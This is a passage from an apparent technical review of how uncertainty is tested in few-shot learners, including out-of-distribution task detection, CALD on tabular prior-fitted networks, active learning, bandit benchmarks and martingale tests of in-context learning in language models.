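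The parabola 0.1x² + 0.5, measured at x = −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, is an example of an unfamiliar task. The closest line through the origin is flat and misses the outer points by 2.1, which is 42 standard deviations of the noise. The closest sine wave with the training wavelength and offset misses every point by at least 0.34, or about seven standard deviations. Any method that even roughly calculates the probability of such large misses will detect that the task is unfamiliar. With the noise of 0.3 from the PLATIPUS test, the sine wave would miss by only one to two standard deviations per point, and the parabola would be much harder to recognise as unfamiliar.

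#### When the score points the wrong way

Deep kernel transfer was usually less uncertain on the unfamiliar tasks, which were parabolas, than on familiar ones, giving an AUROC of 0.195. Park and colleagues point out that its distance-based uncertainty is better suited to detecting unfamiliar queries than unfamiliar tasks. Inputs presumably come from the same range in every task, so this would explain an AUROC near 0.5, but it doesn't explain why uncertainty was lower on parabolas.

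One possible reason is that the unfamiliar curves were flatter. With the ranges above, a sine wave's values have an average variance of about 4, compared with 2.8 for a line and 1.3 for a parabola. A score that mainly reflects how widely the labels vary would rank parabolas as least surprising.

The NLL of the context labels can fail in the same way. In the earlier example with one unknown weight, a familiar label at φ = 1 follows a bell curve around 0 with variance 1.25. If every label in an unfamiliar family were exactly 0, each context set would get the lowest possible NLL, and the AUROC would be 0. A better detector would also flag context sets with unusually low NLL.

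To flag unfamiliar tasks using the NLL, the designer computes it for many familiar tasks and sets a threshold that few of them exceed. The designer must set a separate threshold for each number of context points, because the NLL is a total over all the labels.

### Harmful and harmless shifts in tables

An unfamiliar input matters to a user mainly if it makes the predictions worse. *When to Trust a PFN* introduces CALD, a detector meant to raise an alarm only when a shift in the data reduces accuracy. The tests use two prior-fitted networks, TabPFN 2.5 and TabICLv2. The context table stays the same, and the detector checks whether a batch of 128 new, unlabelled rows comes from the same distribution. This tests the detection of unfamiliar queries, but doesn't show whether TabPFN would recognise an entire table that its training program could not have generated.

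CALD works as follows:

1. Set aside some labelled familiar rows, called the anchor set, and record the model's predictions for the new batch.
2. Adjust the last part of the network for 50 small steps, with two goals: to predict the anchor labels correctly, and to give low probability to its own original predictions for the batch.
3. Record the loss on the anchor set, then restore the original weights.
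4. Repeat this for 50 batches of familiar rows. Raise an alarm if the loss for the new batch is lower than about 95% of the losses for the familiar ones.

A low loss is a sign that the batch is unfamiliar. If the batch resembles the anchor set, the network can't change its answers on the batch without also spoiling its answers on the anchor rows, so the loss stays high. If the batch lies in a different region of the network's internal features, the network can change its answers on the batch with little effect on the anchor rows.

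In symbols, let g be the gradient of the anchor loss, h the gradient of the disagreement loss and η the step size. One step changes the anchor loss by approximately

−η(‖g‖² + g · h)

Suppose ‖g‖² = 1, η = 0.01 and the gradients stay constant. If g · h = −0.8, as might happen with a familiar batch, the anchor loss falls by 0.10 over 50 steps. If g · h = −0.1, it falls by 0.45.

With 50 familiar batches, the chance of a false alarm on a new familiar batch is at most 5% + 1/51, or about 7%, if the settings are fixed in advance. The proof that unfamiliar batches produce lower losses applies only to extreme shifts, and its condition held on none of the ten datasets tested. But the gradients conflicted less on shifted batches in nine of those ten datasets, so the mechanism seems to be real.

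#### Results on 14 datasets

Seven of the datasets are ordinary tables on subjects such as heart disease, income and bank marketing. The remaining seven consist of features that other networks extracted from images or text. The change in accuracy after the shift ranged from a gain of 9.4 percentage points to a loss of 83.5. *When to Trust a PFN* counts a shift as harmful if accuracy falls by more than 4.8 points, which makes seven shifts harmful and seven harmless.

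The paper compares CALD with 15 other detectors, each with its threshold set for 5% false alarms on unshifted data. The table shows how often some of them raised an alarm, averaged over the seven datasets in each group.

| Detector | Harmful shifts | Harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Model's highest class probability | 95% | 55% |
| Entropy of the model's prediction | 96% | 58% |
| Difference between the input distributions (MMD) | 94% | 83% |
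| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 65% | 39% |
| CALD on TabPFN 2.5 | 77% | 53% |
| CALD on TabICLv2 | 95% | 43% |

The two scores that use the model's confidence caught most harmful shifts, but also raised alarms on more than half of the harmless batches. Comparing the input distributions directly was worse, because it detects almost any change. CALD on TabICLv2 had the best balance between catching harmful shifts and avoiding unnecessary alarms, though it was only modestly better than the model's highest class probability. On TabPFN, CALD caught fewer harmful shifts than the highest class probability and raised almost as many unnecessary alarms.

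CALD raised false alarms on at least 92% of the batches from the bank marketing and diabetes datasets, both classed as harmless. On the heart disease data, where accuracy fell by 15.6 points, it flagged only 71% of the batches. On TabPFN, it missed 81% of the batches from Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images, where accuracy fell by 8.9 points. *When to Trust a PFN* suggests that TabPFN's smaller decoder, the part that CALD adjusts, may be the cause.

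These results depend partly on the boundary of 4.8 points, which is the smallest loss of accuracy that a statistical test can reliably establish with 1,280 cases, not the smallest that matters. Accuracy fell by 4.4 points on the bank data and by 4.5 on CelebA, a collection of photographs of faces. If the boundary were 4 points, CALD's false alarms on the bank data would count as correct, and its lack of an alarm on CelebA with TabICLv2 would count as a miss.

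The main results also relied on tuning that a user could not repeat, because CALD's step size was chosen for each dataset and model using data already known to be shifted. The limit on false alarms therefore doesn't cover these results. A step size fixed in advance gave similar detection on average and kept false alarms close to the limit, and those results better indicate how CALD would work in practice.

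CALD would also be hard to use with a few-shot learner, because it needs labelled anchor rows in addition to the context set, and enough familiar rows for the comparison batches. A user with only five labelled examples would have neither.

#### Why a detector without labels cannot track harm perfectly

*When to Trust a PFN* proves a simple formula for the loss of accuracy:

accuracy loss = average over familiar cases of (r − 1) × error

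Here r is how many times as common a case is after the shift as before it, and the error is 1 if the model gets the case wrong and 0 if it is right. Only changes in the number of cases the model gets wrong affect the result.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and all its errors fall in one group of cases. Three shifts could each move 10% of the cases:

- If the error-prone group doubles from 10% to 20% of all cases, accuracy falls to 80%.
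- If the group disappears, accuracy rises to 100%.
- If the cases move between two groups that the model handles correctly, accuracy stays at 90%.

A detector that measures only how far the inputs have moved can't distinguish these shifts. Doing so requires labels to identify where the model makes errors. If the inputs stay the same and only their correct labels change, a detector without labels can't detect the shift.

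The paper proposes adding a second signal, the drop in the model's average confidence between the anchor set and the new batch. The combined detector raises an alarm only if both signals do, so it can't produce more false alarms than CALD alone. But the drop in confidence matches the loss of accuracy only if the model stays roughly calibrated on the shifted data, and the main danger is that it won't.

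### Few-shot tests with images

Few-shot image tests mostly check whether a learner recognises unfamiliar queries. *Hyperbolic Dual Feature Augmentation for Open-Environment* (2025) describes few-shot open-set recognition, in which each task has a context set of labelled classes and queries from both those classes and others. The learner must classify queries from the labelled classes and reject the rest. For example, if the context set contains five dog breeds, the learner should reject a photograph of a cat.

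Meta-training can teach a learner to recognise what is unfamiliar. In *Meta-learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Density Estimation in Latent Space* (2022), Iwata and Kumagai randomly choose some classes to be familiar in each round, take unfamiliar examples from the remaining classes, and train the model to separate the two groups. This trains detection directly, but only on unfamiliar examples that resemble those in the training collection.

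*A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026) extends the task to video clips of human actions. It compares thresholds on the model's own confidence with an extra "garbage" class for unknown actions and with a separate network that learns to reject them. It reports AUROC, which does not measure whether the learner labels accepted clips correctly, and a second score that combines detection with classification. The second score tracks the share of known clips that the learner both accepts and labels correctly as the threshold varies. If a threshold accepts 90% of the known clips and the learner labels 80% of those correctly, that share is 72%.

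Half of the queries in this benchmark show unknown actions. If unknown actions were rarer in practice, a larger share of the rejected clips would be false alarms.

#### The choice of unfamiliar images

Another group of benchmarks uses CLIP, a network that has learned to match images with text. The familiar classes are ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and the unfamiliar images come from other image collections. *Background Prompt for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares methods that learn from 1, 4 or 16 labelled images per class with two baselines, MCM and GL-MCM, that use only the class names. The baselines show how much the choice of unfamiliar images matters. "Missed" is the share of unfamiliar images that pass as familiar when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

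| Unfamiliar images | AUROC, MCM | AUROC, GL-MCM | Missed, MCM | Missed, GL-MCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (nature photographs) | 0.946 | 0.967 | 31% | 15% |
| SUN (scenes) | 0.926 | 0.931 | 38% | 30% |
| Places (scenes) | 0.898 | 0.899 | 45% | 39% |
| Textures | 0.861 | 0.836 | 58% | 58% |
| Average | 0.908 | 0.908 | 43% | 35% |

GL-MCM and MCM have the same average AUROC, but GL-MCM is better on nature photographs and MCM is better on textures. A benchmark with only one of these collections would have shown a clear winner. GL-MCM also misses fewer images on average, a difference that does not appear in the average AUROC.

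Other benchmarks add unfamiliar images that are harder to tell apart from familiar ones. *Generalized Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) includes SSB-hard, a set of 49,000 images from 980 easily confused categories. The paper also pairs a ten-class version of ImageNet with 20 similar classes.

The network that supplies the image features can matter as much as the score. *Open Horizons* (2025) tested four scores for recognising unknown classes on three networks with fixed weights. Many few-shot methods start from such networks, although the ones tested were not few-shot learners themselves. With ResNet-50, a score based on distance to the nearest known examples had an AUROC of 0.53, hardly better than guessing. With CLIP, the same score reached 0.88 and was the best of the four. Even with CLIP, a threshold strict enough to reject 95% of the unknown images also rejected 38% of the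 known ones.

"Unfamiliar" has a weaker meaning in tests with CLIP than in tests on curves. CLIP was trained on a vast number of images and captions from the web, which probably included many of the supposedly unfamiliar things. The tests show whether it can detect that an image doesn't belong to any class on the list, but they provide little evidence about images unlike anything in its training.

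### Novelty and error

The best possible detection score depends on the unfamiliar data that the tester chooses. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, give the formula, which follows from a classic result in statistics:

ideal score = (probability of the input among unfamiliar data) / (probability of the input among familiar data)

The ideal score for an input is the ratio of how common it is in the unfamiliar data to how common it is in the familiar data. No other score catches more unfamiliar inputs at the same false-alarm rate. The ideal score depends on which unfamiliar data the tester uses, so an input that scores 10 with one collection might score 0.1 with another in which it is rare. The same reasoning applies to whole context sets. LUMA's NLL uses only the denominator of this ratio, so the tester doesn't have to guess which unfamiliar tasks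 will turn up, but it can fail on some of them, such as the family whose labels were all 0.

The formula also does not include the model's predictions, and an unfamiliar input can be easy for the model, just as a familiar one can be hard. In the CALD tests, for example, the new rows in the income dataset described a different group of people. Most of the detectors raised an alarm every time, but the model's accuracy rose by 9.4 points.

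Paplhám and colleagues measured how far the two goals diverge. They tested 14 ways of estimating knowledge uncertainty on image collections in which several people had labelled each image. One of these, CIFAR-10H, has about 50 labels for each of its 10,000 images. The spread of the labels shows how ambiguous an image is, so the researchers could estimate the model's excess error, which knowledge uncertainty should predict. Excess error is the model's expected loss beyond that of the best possible predictor.

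They then ranked the methods by how well they detected unfamiliar images, and again by how well they identified pictures with a large excess error. On CIFAR-10H, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 when the unfamiliar images were similar to the familiar ones and 0.04 when they were very different. Chance variation in training is unlikely to explain these low correlations, because the rankings by excess error from two separate training runs had a correlation of 0.93. When the models estimated people's ages from photographs of their faces, detection was a better guide to excess error, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.47.

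When methods were ranked by detection on CIFAR-10H, their order was much the same whether the unfamiliar images were similar to the familiar ones or very different (correlation 0.92). These were ordinary image classifiers, though, and the curve tests show that few-shot learners can be less consistent. A tester should therefore use several families of unfamiliar tasks, some close to the training tasks and some far from them, and report the learner's error and detection rate on each.

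## Testing uncertainty through the decisions it guides

If a learner's uncertainty is informative, a program that acts on it should make better decisions than one that ignores it. Researchers test this by using the uncertainty to choose which examples to label or which actions to try, and then measuring the error or the reward. These tests measure something users care about, but the results are harder to interpret than a calibration score because a good result can also come from the decision rule or the learner's accuracy.

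### Choosing which examples to label

In active learning, the learner chooses which inputs a person should label next. Finn and colleagues tested PLATIPUS this way on their sine waves and straight lines. The model started with five points from a small part of the input range and could request up to five more. For each request, it sampled several curves that fit the points so far and chose the position where the curves differed most. Ordinary MAML produces only one curve, so it received extra points at random positions.

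With one to three extra points, PLATIPUS's error fell much further than MAML's. But the comparison changed both the learner and the way of choosing points, so it doesn't show how much the uncertainty contributed. Random choice is also a weak baseline, because some random points land next to points the learner already has.

The earlier example of a straight line with points at −5, −4.5, −4, −3.5 and −3 shows how weak this test is. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, the fitted line's average squared error between −5 and 5 is 0.89. A sixth point at a random position lowers this to 0.28 on average, and a sixth point at 5 lowers it to 0.03. The predictive variance is largest at 5, which is also the position furthest from the existing points, so a rule that always chose the most distant position would do just as well here without any uncertainty estimate. A better test would also run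 PLATIPUS with random points and with the most distant points, and give MAML the points that PLATIPUS chose.

Kim and colleagues made a fairer comparison with Bayesian MAML. Each task had five classes of images, with one labelled image per class and 20 unlabelled images. Bayesian MAML and an ensemble of ordinary MAML models each repeatedly requested a label for the image whose predicted probabilities had the highest entropy, meaning they were the most evenly spread. Bayesian MAML was more accurate, and its lead grew as it received more labels. But once all 20 images were labelled, both learners had the same examples, so any remaining lead must come from how they learn and not from which images they chose.

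#### Active learning with tables

*Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) tested active learning with TabPFN. It represents knowledge uncertainty by a credal set, a set of plausible probability distributions. The method adds the same constant to TabPFN's score for one class in every prediction and finds how far this constant can move up or down before the likelihood of the labelled data falls below a fraction α of its original value. The two extreme constants give a range of probabilities for that class at every query.

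Suppose a model gives class A a probability of 0.8 on ten labelled rows, and eight of them belong to A. The range is 0.71 to 0.88 with α = 0.8, and 0.53 to 0.96 with α = 0.2.

In the experiment, TabPFN started with twice as many labelled rows as there were classes, and each round added that many again. On the benchmark datasets that Hofman and colleagues plot, choosing the rows with the most uncertain probabilities gave better accuracy than choosing rows at random.

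Random choice was the only baseline here too. Choosing the rows where TabPFN is least confident would have been a stronger one, and comparing against it would show whether credal sets help. Each range depends only on TabPFN's ordinary probability for the query and on constants shared by all queries, so the credal set contains no information about a row that the ordinary probabilities lack.

Hofman and colleagues also varied α on three datasets and found that accuracy improved as α rose to 0.8, then levelled off. With a small α, the ranges are so wide that most rows look about equally uncertain, and the useful ordering of rows by uncertainty is lost. But the wider ranges always contain the narrower ones, so they include the true probability at least as often. Lowering α can therefore improve a learner's coverage while making its choices worse.

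In *When, Where, How*, Frey (2026) compared ten rules for choosing which rows to label on 20 datasets, using TabICL and TabPFN. The context set started with one row per class and grew by ten rows at a time, usually to 100. Rules that spread the labels across the input space did best for the first few dozen labels, but rules based on the model's predictions overtook them later. Users of few-shot learners rarely get past the first few dozen labels, so they would rarely reach the point where prediction-based rules do better.

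Frey's own rule, EPIC, scores a candidate row by how informative its label would be about the queries. It adds the row to the context set with each possible label in turn and compares the resulting predictions. Suppose TabPFN gives each of two candidate rows a 50% chance of belonging to class A. Labelling the first would move the probability for a query to 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the label, while labelling the second would leave it at 0.5. EPIC scores the first row 0.37 and the second 0, although their own labels are equally uncertain.

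EPIC produced better final models than the best earlier rule on 15 of the 20 datasets. The rows it selected also improved gradient-boosted decision trees, a different kind of model, more than the trees' own selection rules did. So the rows were informative in general, not just for the model used to choose them. However, a much simpler rule, which labels the nearest neighbours of the most uncertain queries, did about as well with an eighth of the computation. Rules that used the queries' locations but no uncertainty also beat random choice.

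### Several explanations for the same examples

The face test for PLATIPUS, mentioned at the start, checks whether a learner finds the different rules that could explain its examples. Three two-attribute rules fit each context set equally well, because the positive photographs share three attributes. Finn and colleagues score a learner as follows:

1. Sample several classifiers that have adapted to the context set.
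2. Match each classifier to whichever of the three rules best fits its answers.
3. Count the rules that have at least one classifier, and average this count over many context sets.

The result is the coverage score, which ranges from 1 to 3. Accuracy is the share of photographs that the classifiers label correctly under the rules they match. The weight in the table sets how strongly training penalizes the difference between PLATIPUS's two distributions of starting weights.

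| Method | Rules covered (of 3) | Accuracy | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 1.00 | 89.0% | 0.73 |
| MAML with added noise | 1.89 | 84.3% | 0.68 |
| PLATIPUS, weight 0.05 | 1.59 | 88.3% | 0.67 |
| PLATIPUS, weight 0.15 | 1.94 | 87.8% | 0.56 |

MAML with added noise is the most useful comparison. It covers almost as many rules as PLATIPUS, so coverage alone is easy to achieve. Ten classifiers answering at random, each equally likely to match any rule, would cover 2.95 rules on average. PLATIPUS's advantage is that it covers 1.94 rules while losing only about one percentage point of accuracy, whereas adding noise lowers MAML's accuracy by almost five points.

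The score doesn't measure how evenly the classifiers are spread across the three rules, even though the rules are equally well supported. If nine classifiers match one rule and one matches another, the coverage is 2, the same as for an even split between the two. Even the better version of PLATIPUS misses about one rule in three.

Still, the test shows how predictions are related, which a single confidence value cannot. Suppose the shared attributes are a hat, a smile and glasses, and the rule requires a positive photograph to have a particular two of them. Three new photographs each show a different pair. A learner that weighs the possible rules equally gives each photograph a one-third chance of being positive. Those probabilities are correct, but they don't show that exactly one of the photographs is positive. A user who treated them as independent would calculate a 30% chance that none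 was positive and a 26% chance that at least two were. With the sampled classifiers, the user can see the competing rules and ask a person which one is meant.

### Bandits

In a contextual bandit, a learner repeatedly sees a situation, chooses one of several actions and receives that action's reward, without learning what the others would have given. Its regret is the total reward it missed compared with always choosing the best action. To keep regret low, it has to try uncertain actions often enough to find good ones, but not so often that it wastes many rounds.

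Thompson sampling is a standard way to do this. In each round, the learner draws one possible reward function from its posterior and takes the action that is best under that function. Suppose it predicts a reward of 5 for action A, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 4 for action B, with a standard deviation of 2. It will choose B in about 31% of rounds. If it wrongly gives B a standard deviation of 0.2, it will choose B about four times in a million, so it will probably never find out whether B is better.

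#### The wheel bandit

Some bandit problems made from real data need little exploration, so an accurate learner can do well on them with poor uncertainty estimates. Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018) therefore designed an artificial problem, the wheel bandit, in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*. Each situation is a random point in a circle of radius 1, and the learner chooses one of five actions. One action always gives a reward of about 1.2. The other four usually give 1.0, but if the point is further than δ from the centre, one of them gives 50, and which one depends on the quarter of the circle the point is in. The outer ring where this reward is available contains 75% of points when δ is 0.5, but only 2% when δ is 0.99.

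In *Neural Processes*, Garnelo and colleagues pre-trained a neural process and MAML on wheels with random values of δ. They compared both with NeuralLinear, a Bayesian regression on a network's features that was not pre-trained. Ravi and Beatson (2019), in *Amortized Bayesian Meta-Learning*, used the same pre-training scheme. Their learner has a mean and a variance for every network weight and adapts both to the new task. The table gives regret as a percentage of the regret from choosing at random.

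| Study | Learner | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | NeuralLinear | 0.95 | 4.65 | 9.56 | 49.63 |
| 2018 | MAML | 2.95 | 4.84 | 7.01 | 22.93 |
| 2018 | Neural process | 1.60 | 3.31 | 5.71 | 22.13 |
| 2019, 80,000 rounds | MAML | 0.20 | 1.02 | 2.10 | 9.81 |
| 2019, 80,000 rounds | Bayesian learner | 0.22 | 0.66 | 1.03 | 4.66 |
| 2019, 2,000 rounds | MAML | 1.79 | 6.08 | 16.80 | 55.53 |
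| 2019, 2,000 rounds | Bayesian learner | 1.36 | 3.51 | 7.21 | 35.04 |

The Bayesian learner had about half of MAML's regret on the harder wheels over 80,000 rounds. This fits the idea that uncertainty helps most when a task needs more exploration. But MAML did well for a method that doesn't predict variance. In the 2019 study, it beat NeuralLinear at every δ even though it always took the action with the highest predicted reward. In the 2018 study, it nearly tied with the neural process at δ = 0.99.

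The pre-training explains much of this. Because δ was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a point at distance r from the centre of a new wheel lies in the ring with probability r. The right action for that quarter therefore gives an average reward of 50r + (1 − r), which exceeds the safe action's 1.2 almost everywhere in the circle. A learner that has learned this average will try the risky action because its expected reward is higher. If the action fails at distance 0.7, a point at distance 0.9 still has a two-thirds chance of lying in the ring, so the learner should try again there. A pre-trained learner therefore needs little deliberate exploration on this problem, so low regret is only weak evidence of good uncertainty estimates.

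MAML's regret at δ = 0.99 also differed widely between the two studies, at 22.93 in the 2018 study and 9.81 over 80,000 rounds in the 2019 study. This gap of about 13 points is larger than the gaps between MAML and the better-performing methods in the same comparisons, which were 0.8 points for the neural process and about 5 points for the Bayesian learner. Implementation details evidently matter a great deal. All the test wheels came from the range used in pre-training, so neither study tests exploration on an unfamiliar task.

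#### Newer bandit tests

*Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits* (2025) still uses the wheel bandit, alongside a linear problem whose posterior has an exact formula. On the linear problem, exact Thompson sampling serves as a reference, and any extra regret must come from the approximate methods.

*PFN-TS* (Tan, Ng and colleagues, 2026) applies Thompson sampling to TabICL. A prior-fitted network's prediction of the next reward includes the noise in individual rewards, but Thompson sampling needs the uncertainty about the average reward. Suppose the learner has determined exactly that actions A and B have average rewards of 5 and 4, and each reward has noise with a standard deviation of 2. If it sampled from its predictions of the next reward, it would still choose B 36% of the time, however long it ran.

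To isolate the uncertainty about the average, PFN-TS checks how much the predicted mean has changed as the data grew. It makes the prediction from the first 2 examples, then the first 4, 8, 16 and so on. If the mean changes by D between s and t examples, the method computes

D² × st / (t − s)

for each step, averages the results and divides by the number of examples at the last step. For example, if the predicted mean is 3.0, 4.0, 3.5 and 3.7 after 2, 4, 8 and 16 examples, the three terms are 4, 2 and 0.64. Their average is 2.21, and dividing by 16 gives a variance of 0.14. With only five examples there would be a single term, from the step between 2 and 4, so the estimate would be very rough.

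PFN-TS had the best average rank on problems with nonlinear rewards, both synthetic and made from classification datasets. It also had the highest estimated value when Tan and colleagues evaluated it on past data from a health app trial. These are good results for a general-purpose network that was not trained on bandits, though they also reflect TabICL's accuracy.

The theory gives less assurance. Tan and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much the regret can exceed that of exact Thompson sampling. The bound multiplies the sampling error in each round by the number of rounds left, then adds up the results. Early errors count most because they affect all the data that follow. Over 1,000 rounds, a constant error of 1% would make this bound about five times the largest possible regret, so the guarantee is informative only if the approximation is extremely good.

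### Decisions that need joint predictions

To choose between two actions, a learner has to compare two predictions, and the comparison depends on whether their errors occur together. Suppose a learner predicts that one machine will draw 5 kilowatts and another 4.5, each with a standard deviation of 1. For a correlation ρ between the errors, the variances of the total and the difference are

Var(total) = 2 + 2ρ

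Var(difference) = 2 − 2ρ

Two learners could agree on these means and standard deviations but disagree on ρ:

| | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Shared errors (ρ = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the total exceeds 12.5 kilowatts | 1.7% | 6.4% |
| Chance that the second machine draws more | 36% | 5.7% |

An engineer deciding whether the circuit can carry both machines should worry more if the errors are shared. Someone choosing the more economical machine should worry less, because a shared error affects both predictions equally and mostly cancels out of the comparison. Scores that treat the queries separately cannot distinguish these learners.

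The joint NLL of both outcomes can distinguish the two learners. If both machines draw 1 kilowatt more than predicted, it is 2.8 for the learner with independent errors and 1.2 for the one with shared errors. If one machine draws 1 kilowatt more and the other 1 kilowatt less, it is 2.8 for the learner with independent errors and 20.7 for the one with shared errors. When a decision will depend on several queries from the same task, testers should therefore score those queries together.

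Neural processes with a latent variable are well suited to such decisions because one draw of the variable produces a whole curve. Garnelo and colleagues used this to search for the lowest point of an unknown function. At each step, they drew a curve, measured the function at the curve's minimum and added the result to the context set. The search took 26% as many steps as random search, compared with 14% for a Gaussian process given the correct smoothness. If they had drawn a new value of the latent variable at each position, neighbouring points would not have been linked, and the location of the minimum would often have been due to chance.

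When PFN-TS uses one model for all actions, it takes a shortcut by drawing each action's reward independently. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a fully Bayesian method would draw the rewards jointly. As with the two machines, independent draws can lead to needless exploration. EPIC has a similar weakness when it selects ten rows at once. Frey warns that, because it scores each row separately, it may select near-duplicates, even though labelling one would make the others much less informative.

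### Separating the uncertainty from the decision rule

A tester can measure how much the uncertainty contributes by keeping the learner and the decision rule fixed and shuffling the uncertainty scores among the candidates. If the results stay the same, the scores were not helping. The tester can also swap decision rules between learners. In the wheel test, for instance, the Bayesian learner could always take the action with the highest average prediction, as MAML did. Any advantage it kept would come from better reward predictions.

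Uncertainty that passes these checks may still be badly calibrated. Active learning usually depends only on the order of the uncertainty scores. If a learner's standard deviations were all a tenth of the correct size, it would still request the same labels, but its 90% intervals would contain only 13% of the true values. Thompson sampling is more sensitive to the size of the uncertainty, though a learner whose predictions are too wide may lose only a little reward to extra exploration. In safe control and optimisation, standard deviations that are far too small could lead the learner to choose an action that breaks a machine.

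The choice between acting and deferring gives a stricter test, because it compares a probability with a fixed threshold. In the earlier payoff example, a wrong action cost 20 and the threshold for acting was 0.905. If a wrong action costs L instead, the threshold is

(L − 1) / (L + 1)

The threshold is 0.67 for L = 5 and 0.98 for L = 100. A test with only one penalty would miss any miscalibration that leaves the probabilities on the correct side of its threshold. With several penalties and separate results for familiar and unfamiliar tasks, the average payoff would show at which penalties a user can rely on the learner's confidence.

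## Language models that learn from examples in the prompt

Most of the tests described so far require knowing which tasks the learner was meta-trained on. Outsiders rarely know this about large language models, which are probably the most widely used few-shot learners.

Given a prompt with four film reviews marked "positive" or "negative" and an unmarked fifth, a language model can predict the missing word without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. The four marked reviews are the context set and the fifth is the query. The model's original training on next-word prediction over a vast amount of text serves as meta-training. Much of that text contains runs of similar items, such as lists, tables and solved exercises, and each run works like a small task. A prior-fitted network (PFN) learns in much the same way, but its tasks come from a program that its designers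 wrote.

### Three ways to measure confidence

A language model's label probabilities can be used as one candidate for its predictive distribution. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The tester takes the probabilities of the permitted labels and rescales them to sum to 1. If a label has several tokens, the tester multiplies each token's probability given the tokens before it. For example, a label whose two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.4 before rescaling.

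Rescaling the probabilities of the permitted answers to sum to 1 can hide that the model gave most of its probability to other words. If the model gives 0.3 to "positive", 0.1 to "negative" and 0.6 to other words, the rescaled probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) therefore reports the total probability of the permitted answers separately.

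Another option is to ask the model the same question many times and count its answers, but this is less precise. With 20 answers, the estimate of a true 80% share is typically off by 9 percentage points, and an answer with a 2% probability is missing from two out of three such samples.

The tester can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

Agreement between repeated runs, the probability of the final answer label, and the model's stated confidence can differ widely, especially if the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Suppose that seven of ten runs end in answer A and three in answer B. By the end of each run, the reasoning has largely determined the answer, so the final label gets a probability of 0.99. When the model is asked how confident it is, its stated confidence is 90%. If it is right on 70% of such questions, only the agreement between runs is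 calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that these measures are not interchangeable and that every test should specify which one it uses.

Anyone who can prompt a closed model can ask it how confident it is and collect repeated answers, though each repetition costs money. Label probabilities are available only if the provider releases them. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, obtained them for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but cite limited access as one reason they did not test more closed models. In ordinary use, people and the programs that act on a model's answers see only its text.

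Language models, like other networks that output only their total uncertainty, don't separate uncertainty due to noise from uncertainty due to missing knowledge. One way to separate them is to have the model continue the data, as TabMGP does with TabPFN, but this works only if the model's predictions behave like those of a Bayesian learner.

### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

Language models are trained to minimise the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the next token, much as PFNs are trained to minimise the NLL of hidden labels. An ideal PFN trained this way outputs the exact posterior predictive distribution, so researchers have asked whether language models approximate one too.

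Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, analyse a transformer trained on regression tasks from several families, such as straight lines and curves. They split its average squared error, measured against the true function, into two parts:

average error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the network's prediction and an ideal Bayesian predictor's. The posterior variance is the error that even the ideal predictor makes, so more training can reduce only the gap. These two parts resemble the amortization and context errors of PFNs.

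Wakayama and Suzuki then consider a shift in the inputs, with the tasks and the noise unchanged. The gap changes by at most a constant times the distance between the old and new distributions of prompts. The posterior variance depends on the new inputs but not on the network, so they conclude that the shift affects only the gap.

This limits how useful the posterior variance is as a warning of error. In the earlier example with one unknown weight, the ideal prediction at φ = 3 is 2.4, with a posterior variance of 1.8. Suppose a network trained only on values of φ between −1 and 1 predicts 1.0 there. Its expected squared error is the posterior variance plus the squared gap between the two predictions, or 1.8 + 1.4² = 3.76. Even a user who knew the exact posterior variance would therefore underestimate the expected squared error by more than half.

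The variance still gives some warning, because it is higher at φ = 3 than at φ = 1, where it is 0.2. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the gap, so the gap may barely grow. But a user can't get the posterior variance from the model, because it is a property of the ideal predictor and the network in this theory outputs a single number. The result also doesn't cover unfamiliar tasks, because it assumes every task comes from the training distribution.

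Wakayama and Suzuki also prove that the ideal predictor identifies the right family of tasks very quickly, provided that family was among those in training. In their experiments with a small transformer, about three examples were often enough. If the right family wasn't in training, the predictor could settle on a wrong one just as quickly, much as the earlier Bayesian learner became 99.97% sure of one of two wrong functions.

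#### The martingale test

The main evidence against the Bayesian account comes from *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024), which tests the martingale property. This is the rule behind TabMGP that simulated data should not change a learner's predictions on average.

Suppose a Bayesian learner initially considers every recovery rate equally likely, then sees five patients, three of whom recover. It gives the next patient a 4/7 chance of recovery. If it simulates a recovery and adds it to the data, the chance for the following patient rises to 5/8. If it simulates a failure, the chance falls to 4/8. The average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 4/7 × 5/8 + 3/7 × 4/8 = 4/7, the same as before. If the average moved to 0.7 instead, the learner would have changed its prediction without any new evidence.

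The test has four steps:

1. Put a series of random values in the prompt.
2. Have the model continue the series many times.
3. Check whether the average value stays the same along the continuations, and whether later changes are unrelated to earlier values.
4. Compare the results with the range that a Bayesian model produces under the same procedure.

The models, which included Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now old. With 50 values of 0 or 1 in the prompt, most of them stayed within the Bayesian range for 25 further values. GPT-4 was the main exception. Over 100 further values, the models left the range more often. With 100 normally distributed values in the prompt, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the test.

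Some failures are expected in long continuations. A model with a 1% chance of going off track at each step has a 63% chance of doing so within 100 steps. Falck and colleagues therefore gave more weight to short continuations, but the normally distributed series failed even in those.

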